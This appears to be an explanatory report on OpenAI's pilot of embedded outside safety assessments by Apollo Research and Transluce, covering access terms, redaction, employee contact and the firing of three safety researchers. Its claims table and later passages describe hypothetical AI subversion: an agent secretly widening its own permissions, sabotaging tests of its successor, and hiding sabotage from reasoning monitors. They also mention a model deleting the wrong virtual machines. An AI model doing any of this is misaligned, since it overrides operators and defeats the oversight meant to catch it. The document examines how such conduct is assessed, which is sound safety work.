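Apollo Research wants to know whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. It calls this subversion. The pilot divides the subject into four claims that evidence could support or refute, because a general question like "is the model trustworthy?" would be almost impossible to settle in four months. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

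| Claim | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks, rewards and checkpoints | A task that paid the model more when it switched off a check |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion | Test results and new experiments | A model that sabotages a test of its successor |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs and flagged behaviour | An agent that secretly widened its own permissions |
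| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Raw chains of thought and monitoring systems | Sabotage with nothing suspicious in the reasoning |

To check the claim about training, Apollo Research needs a method it had already argued for, which it calls a training-run assessment. The assessor examines the tasks, the reward signals, the intermediate copies of the model and the transcripts of its attempts, as well as what the developer did when something seemed wrong. For example, if staff noticed a model cheating on a coding task and removed that task, the final model might pass every test for cheating, and only the training records would show whether it had stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

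The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish, because it is a claim that something never happened. Suppose Apollo Research examines 100,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt at subversion. It could be fairly confident that the true rate was no higher than about 3 in 100,000, because at any higher rate the chance of finding none would be below 5%. But a million sessions might still contain 30 attempts, or 60 if its reviewers recognised only half the attempts they looked at. And if models could plan subversion without leaving visible signs, clean logs would be weak evidence that none had occurred. The claim about internal use therefore depends on the claim about detection, and so does much of the red teaming.

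Splitting the question into four claims will let readers see whether, for example, the evidence on training was good but the evidence on internal use was patchy. In an announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research promises one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims, each including the questions the team could not assess. Cotra's complaint that companies' safety claims are too vague to check applies less to these four than to most, although people could still argue at length about what makes an evaluation "strong".

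The weakness is that nobody checks what the claims leave out, such as harm that doesn't involve subversion. A model might openly do something dangerous because a user asked for it, or carelessly delete the wrong virtual machines, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### What Transluce agreed to

Transluce published the most detailed account of its terms, three days before OpenAI's announcement. The terms show how much of an assessment a contract can decide before anyone examines a model.

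**Scoped access.** Transluce will get at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and may run some of its own tests. It must ask OpenAI for any further access, and OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good safeguard against OpenAI quietly narrowing the assessment, because refusing an obvious request will cause OpenAI some embarrassment, but it works only for things that Transluce knows to ask for.

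OpenAI must approve each team member, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, since the team will handle valuable secrets, but a company could also use a vague worry about confidentiality to keep out a persistent critic. OpenAI's general rules for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period would help with the problem METR faced at Anthropic, where a member of METR's team had recently discussed a job with the company.

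**Payment and compute.** Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and supply devices and desks. This division seems right, because assessors who had to pay to run OpenAI's largest models would run fewer tests, and free computing time doesn't enrich them personally.

**Redaction.** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if this meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has the additional protection that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR had less protection with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had the legal power to block a conclusion based on non-public information. OpenAI can still ask Apollo Research to remove confidential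 evidence for a conclusion, which was the main problem with METR's report on Anthropic.

OpenAI can also request a delay before a report is published. If an assessor has found a way past a safeguard, publishing it before the company can fix the safeguard would help attackers. But a delay could also keep a finding out of the news until after a launch. The usual 90-day wait for software flaws may not suit a finding about how a company trains its models. Such a finding may have no obvious fix, which makes it harder to decide when the delay should end.

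Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is probably the most damaging restriction for the public. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch nine out of ten cases of deception by its released models, but only five out of ten by a newer internal model that is better at recognising tests. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second. Staff would already be using the newer model, perhaps to help build its successor, and people outside the company would have had no chance to study it themselves.

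**Appeal.** Transluce must take disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to senior managers and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can also go to the committee directly. The committee, which sits under the OpenAI Foundation's board and is meant to oversee the company independently, will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal models.

So someone responsible for OpenAI's safety will learn about the five missed cases in ten, even if the public doesn't. This improves on an arrangement in which executives could bury a bad result. But the committee belongs to the organisation whose work it is judging, and the public will have no way to compare what the committee read with what it did.

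The six weeks also included only about 30 weekdays, some of them over Christmas and New Year. That is more time than most pre-launch testers have had, but far short of the continuous assessment GovAI recommends. Transluce calls the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

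### What an employee may tell an assessor

Apollo Research's team can talk only to OpenAI researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet approved.

The assessors also cannot freely publish what they hear. Apollo Research can use information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for two weeks in October. If the logs show the gap, Apollo Research can report it, subject to redaction. Otherwise, Apollo Research has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

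There is a decent case for this rule. Employees misremember things or know only one part of a system, so their casual remarks are poor evidence for a public report. An attested fact should be more reliable, because a company has more to lose by signing a false statement than an engineer does by making a mistake in conversation.

A refusal is harder for readers to interpret. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that an undisclosed fact is damaging, and that OpenAI would refuse to attest to 80% of damaging facts and 20% of harmless ones. A refusal should then raise their estimate to about 31%, which is a reason for suspicion but far from proof. Refusals from a company with cautious lawyers would be even less informative.

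Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Such explanations should keep readers from mistaking a restricted investigation for a complete one, though they don't supply any missing evidence.

The approval list could do more harm than the attestation rule. The employee with the most important information may be someone who disagrees with a manager and wants to speak privately. Under Apollo Research's terms, the assessors would have to tell OpenAI that the employee had approached them before hearing what the employee had to say.

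### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees had a recent reason to be careful. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The organisation was probably METR. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR.

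OpenAI said the three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI then defended its decision to fire them, citing a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

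The three gave their own account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee safety at the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied that they had knowingly gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and answered for each of them separately:

- Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies during an unprecedented investigation, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for it.
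- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

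They also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a leaked board memo, but said OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has described only in general terms what the researchers did wrong, and the researchers wrote their letter to defend themselves just after losing their jobs. A company is entitled to dismiss staff who knowingly pass on secrets without permission. But if the rules really were changing from week to week, firing people for misjudging them seems harsh. By Wang's account, her case did not involve an outside organisation.

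The dismissals could make embedded assessment less useful, regardless of who was right. An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after working with outside evaluators will probably say less to the next one, even if they are on the approved list. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of letting companies do so.

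Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November terms partly do this through an approved list and an attestation process, which are clear but much more restrictive than the close, informal cooperation the researchers wanted to protect.

In their letter, the researchers warned that the reasoning of leading models was becoming harder to monitor, and Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. This matters for Apollo Research's claim about detection because, if the trend continues, an assessment that finds subversive reasoning detectable in today's models could be out of date a few months later.

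### How the agreements compare with the pledge

Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI has not yet delivered employee-like access. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's, but accepted less in November.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors had access to the company's internal Slack, which would serve a similar purpose by showing them what staff were telling one another. An assessor who reads only the documents a company has selected can check whether they are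 accurate, but may never learn that engineers have been complaining about a problem that no document mentions.

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He worried that OpenAI was hiring assessors for specific jobs, when auditors need to be able to follow the evidence. Korbak was one of the people OpenAI had fired, so he was not a neutral observer, but the published terms support his factual claims.

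OpenAI said in its defence that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and to help establish good practice across the industry. Ahmad argued that the company was already giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that this access focused on the safety claims that mattered most. OpenAI also presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which fall far short of what Altman had pledged.

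Altman didn't promise a pilot, although starting small is a reasonable way to run something new. Each extra system an outsider can reach is another way for secrets to leak, and OpenAI may learn from the six-week pilot which restrictions it doesn't need. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, and praised the choice of partners. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the September pledge, which looked to him like a retreat.

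Anthropic gave METR's team much broader access but could redact anything non-public, so a more informative public report wasn't guaranteed. OpenAI's assessors might see less and still be able to publish more of their findings, at least about released models. For the most capable internal models, Transluce's terms are worse for both access and publication, because it gets only partial information and can publish no results.

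### Since the announcement

In early December it was still too soon for the main results. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and Apollo Research's four months, counted from the announcement, would end in mid-March. Apollo Research published a paper on 3 December about how reinforcement learning changes models, but the paper appears to be general research, separate from Apollo's two promised reports on OpenAI.

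OpenAI also published something more immediately useful, data on its models' perplexity over time. Mowshowitz reported the release in late November and called it "an excellent sign". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means its predictions are improving. The data give outsiders some direct evidence of how fast OpenAI's models are advancing, without having to work in its offices or ask its permission to publish.
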